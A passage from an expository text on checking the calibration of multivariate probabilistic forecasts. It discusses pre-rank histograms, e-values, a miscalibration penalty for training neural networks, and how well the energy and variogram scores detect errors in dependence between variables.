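E-values led to the same conclusion. Their running product had to reach about 260 to reject calibration at the 5% level, after allowing for three pre-ranks and the five-day lead time. It reached this threshold for the dependence pre-rank under all three methods, for band depth only with the raw ensemble, and for the scale pre-rank under none of the methods.

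The cause is somewhat uncertain because the forecasts were compared with ERA5, which is partly the product of a weather model. If ERA5 is smoother than the real wind, the forecasts will seem to have too little dependence between neighbouring locations. However, Allen and colleagues expect that a comparison with station measurements would show more miscalibration overall.

The wind study also shows which histograms duplicate one another. For the raw ensemble, the outcome's ranks under the average-rank and location pre-ranks had a correlation of 0.95, so drawing both histograms adds little. Ranks under the scale pre-rank had a correlation of 0.83 with those under threshold exceedance and 0.73 with those under dependence. Band depth ranks were almost uncorrelated with any of the others, and isotropy ranks were only weakly correlated with them.

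### Training models to have flat histograms

If a histogram reveals an error, a developer can try to train the error away. Laajil and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that a neural network minimises:

loss = proper score + λ × miscalibration.

Miscalibration is the average gap between a level and the share of PIT values below it, for a chosen pre-rank. A miscalibration of 0.05 means that the share differs from the level by five percentage points on average. Counting PIT values gives a function with jumps, which can't be used for training, so each jump is replaced with a smooth curve. λ was chosen to minimise miscalibration on validation data, provided that the energy score rose by no more than 10%.

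They tested the method on the 18 datasets that Desobry and colleagues, from the same group, had used. The table gives some of the results. In each case, the penalty used the same pre-rank as the test.

| Dataset and pre-rank | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| meps21, location | 0.132 | 0.025 |
| air, scale | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| taxi, principal components | 0.094 | 0.022 |
| wq, scale | 0.355 | 0.311 |
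| scpf, dependence | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| births2, forecast density | 0.418 | 0.428 |

Most gaps shrank to between 0.02 and 0.05, with no systematic loss of accuracy. In the last three rows, the penalty had little or no effect. For scpf, the validation data had led to a λ of zero, so there was no penalty.

These results show that a network can learn to pass the test it was trained on, but not that its other errors disappeared. In the masking example, a penalty on the scale pre-rank alone would not penalize a forecast with a variance of 0.625 and a correlation of 0.2. Desobry and colleagues proposed a combined penalty on the marginal distributions and a joint pre-rank, which would rule out both errors in the example with equal correlations.

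Laajil and colleagues also argue that the principal-component pre-rank reveals dependence errors that the existing pre-ranks miss. In one of their simulations, the forecast had the right variance for the average of ten variables but the wrong variances in other directions. The location histogram was flat and the principal-component histogram was not. However, they report that the scale and dependence histograms also detected the error. The new pre-rank responds to many kinds of error, which makes it useful but less helpful for identifying which one occurred.

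### Do multivariate scores catch what histograms miss?

Errors in different cases can cancel in a histogram but not in a strictly proper score. But researchers disagree about how well one such score, the energy score, detects wrong correlations. Pinson and Tastu (2013) concluded from simulations with two normal variables that it distinguishes poorly between dependence structures. Ziel and Berk (2019) argue against this in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*. They say that the size of a change in a score means little by itself, and that analysts should compare it with the random variation in the difference between two forecasts' scores.

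The main alternative is the variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill introduced in 2015 because it responds more strongly to correlation. It compares observed and forecast differences between every pair of variables:

VS = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)².

The power p is usually 0.5 or 1, and the weights w_ij are often all 1.

When the true correlation between the two towns is 0.8, a forecaster who treats them as independent has an expected energy score of 0.868, compared with 0.843 for the correct forecast. That is only 3% worse, about as much as if both standard deviations were 30% too small. The expected variogram score with p = 1, however, is 3.7 times that of the correct forecast.

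Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, provide a way to compare the scores fairly. Let μ be the average difference between the scores of the wrong and correct forecasts, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference from case to case. With n independent cases, the chance of detecting the error at the 5% level is approximately

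Φ(√n·μ/σ − 1.645).

In the example, μ/σ is about 0.6 for the energy score and 0.8 for the variogram score. With ten cases, the energy score would detect the error about 60% of the time and the variogram score about 83% of the time. With 30 cases, both would nearly always detect it. The 3% change is small but quite consistent, which supports Ziel and Berk. The variogram score is still better at detecting this error, though by much less than you would expect from the percentage changes in the scores.

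The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so it misses some errors that the energy score detects. It uses only differences between variables, so adding the same bias to all of them leaves it unchanged. The forecast with variance 0.625 and correlation 0.2 also gets a perfect result, because the differences between its variables have exactly the right distribution. The scale histogram misses this forecast's error for the same reason, so an analyst who used both would still not detect it. The continuous ranked probability score of each variable would reveal the error.

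Ziel and Berk propose multiplying a score for the copula by a score for the marginal distributions. They report that this distinguishes right from wrong dependence very clearly. However, the copula score requires PIT values from the true marginal distributions, which nobody knows. If the forecast's own PIT values are used instead, a forecast with the wrong spread can get a better copula score than the true distribution. Ziel and Berk therefore replace each PIT value with its rank over the whole evaluation period, which makes the values for every variable uniform.

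Marcotte and colleagues tested five proper scores on 19 types of error, varying the number of variables, the number of cases and the number of draws per forecast. Under realistic conditions, the scores often failed to detect basic errors. Small forecast samples make this worse because they add noise to the score, which increases σ.

A score can also be judged only by comparison with another score. An analyst who didn't know that 0.843 was possible would see nothing wrong with the energy score of 0.868 in the example, but the dome-shaped histogram of the difference between the towns shows the error without any such comparison.
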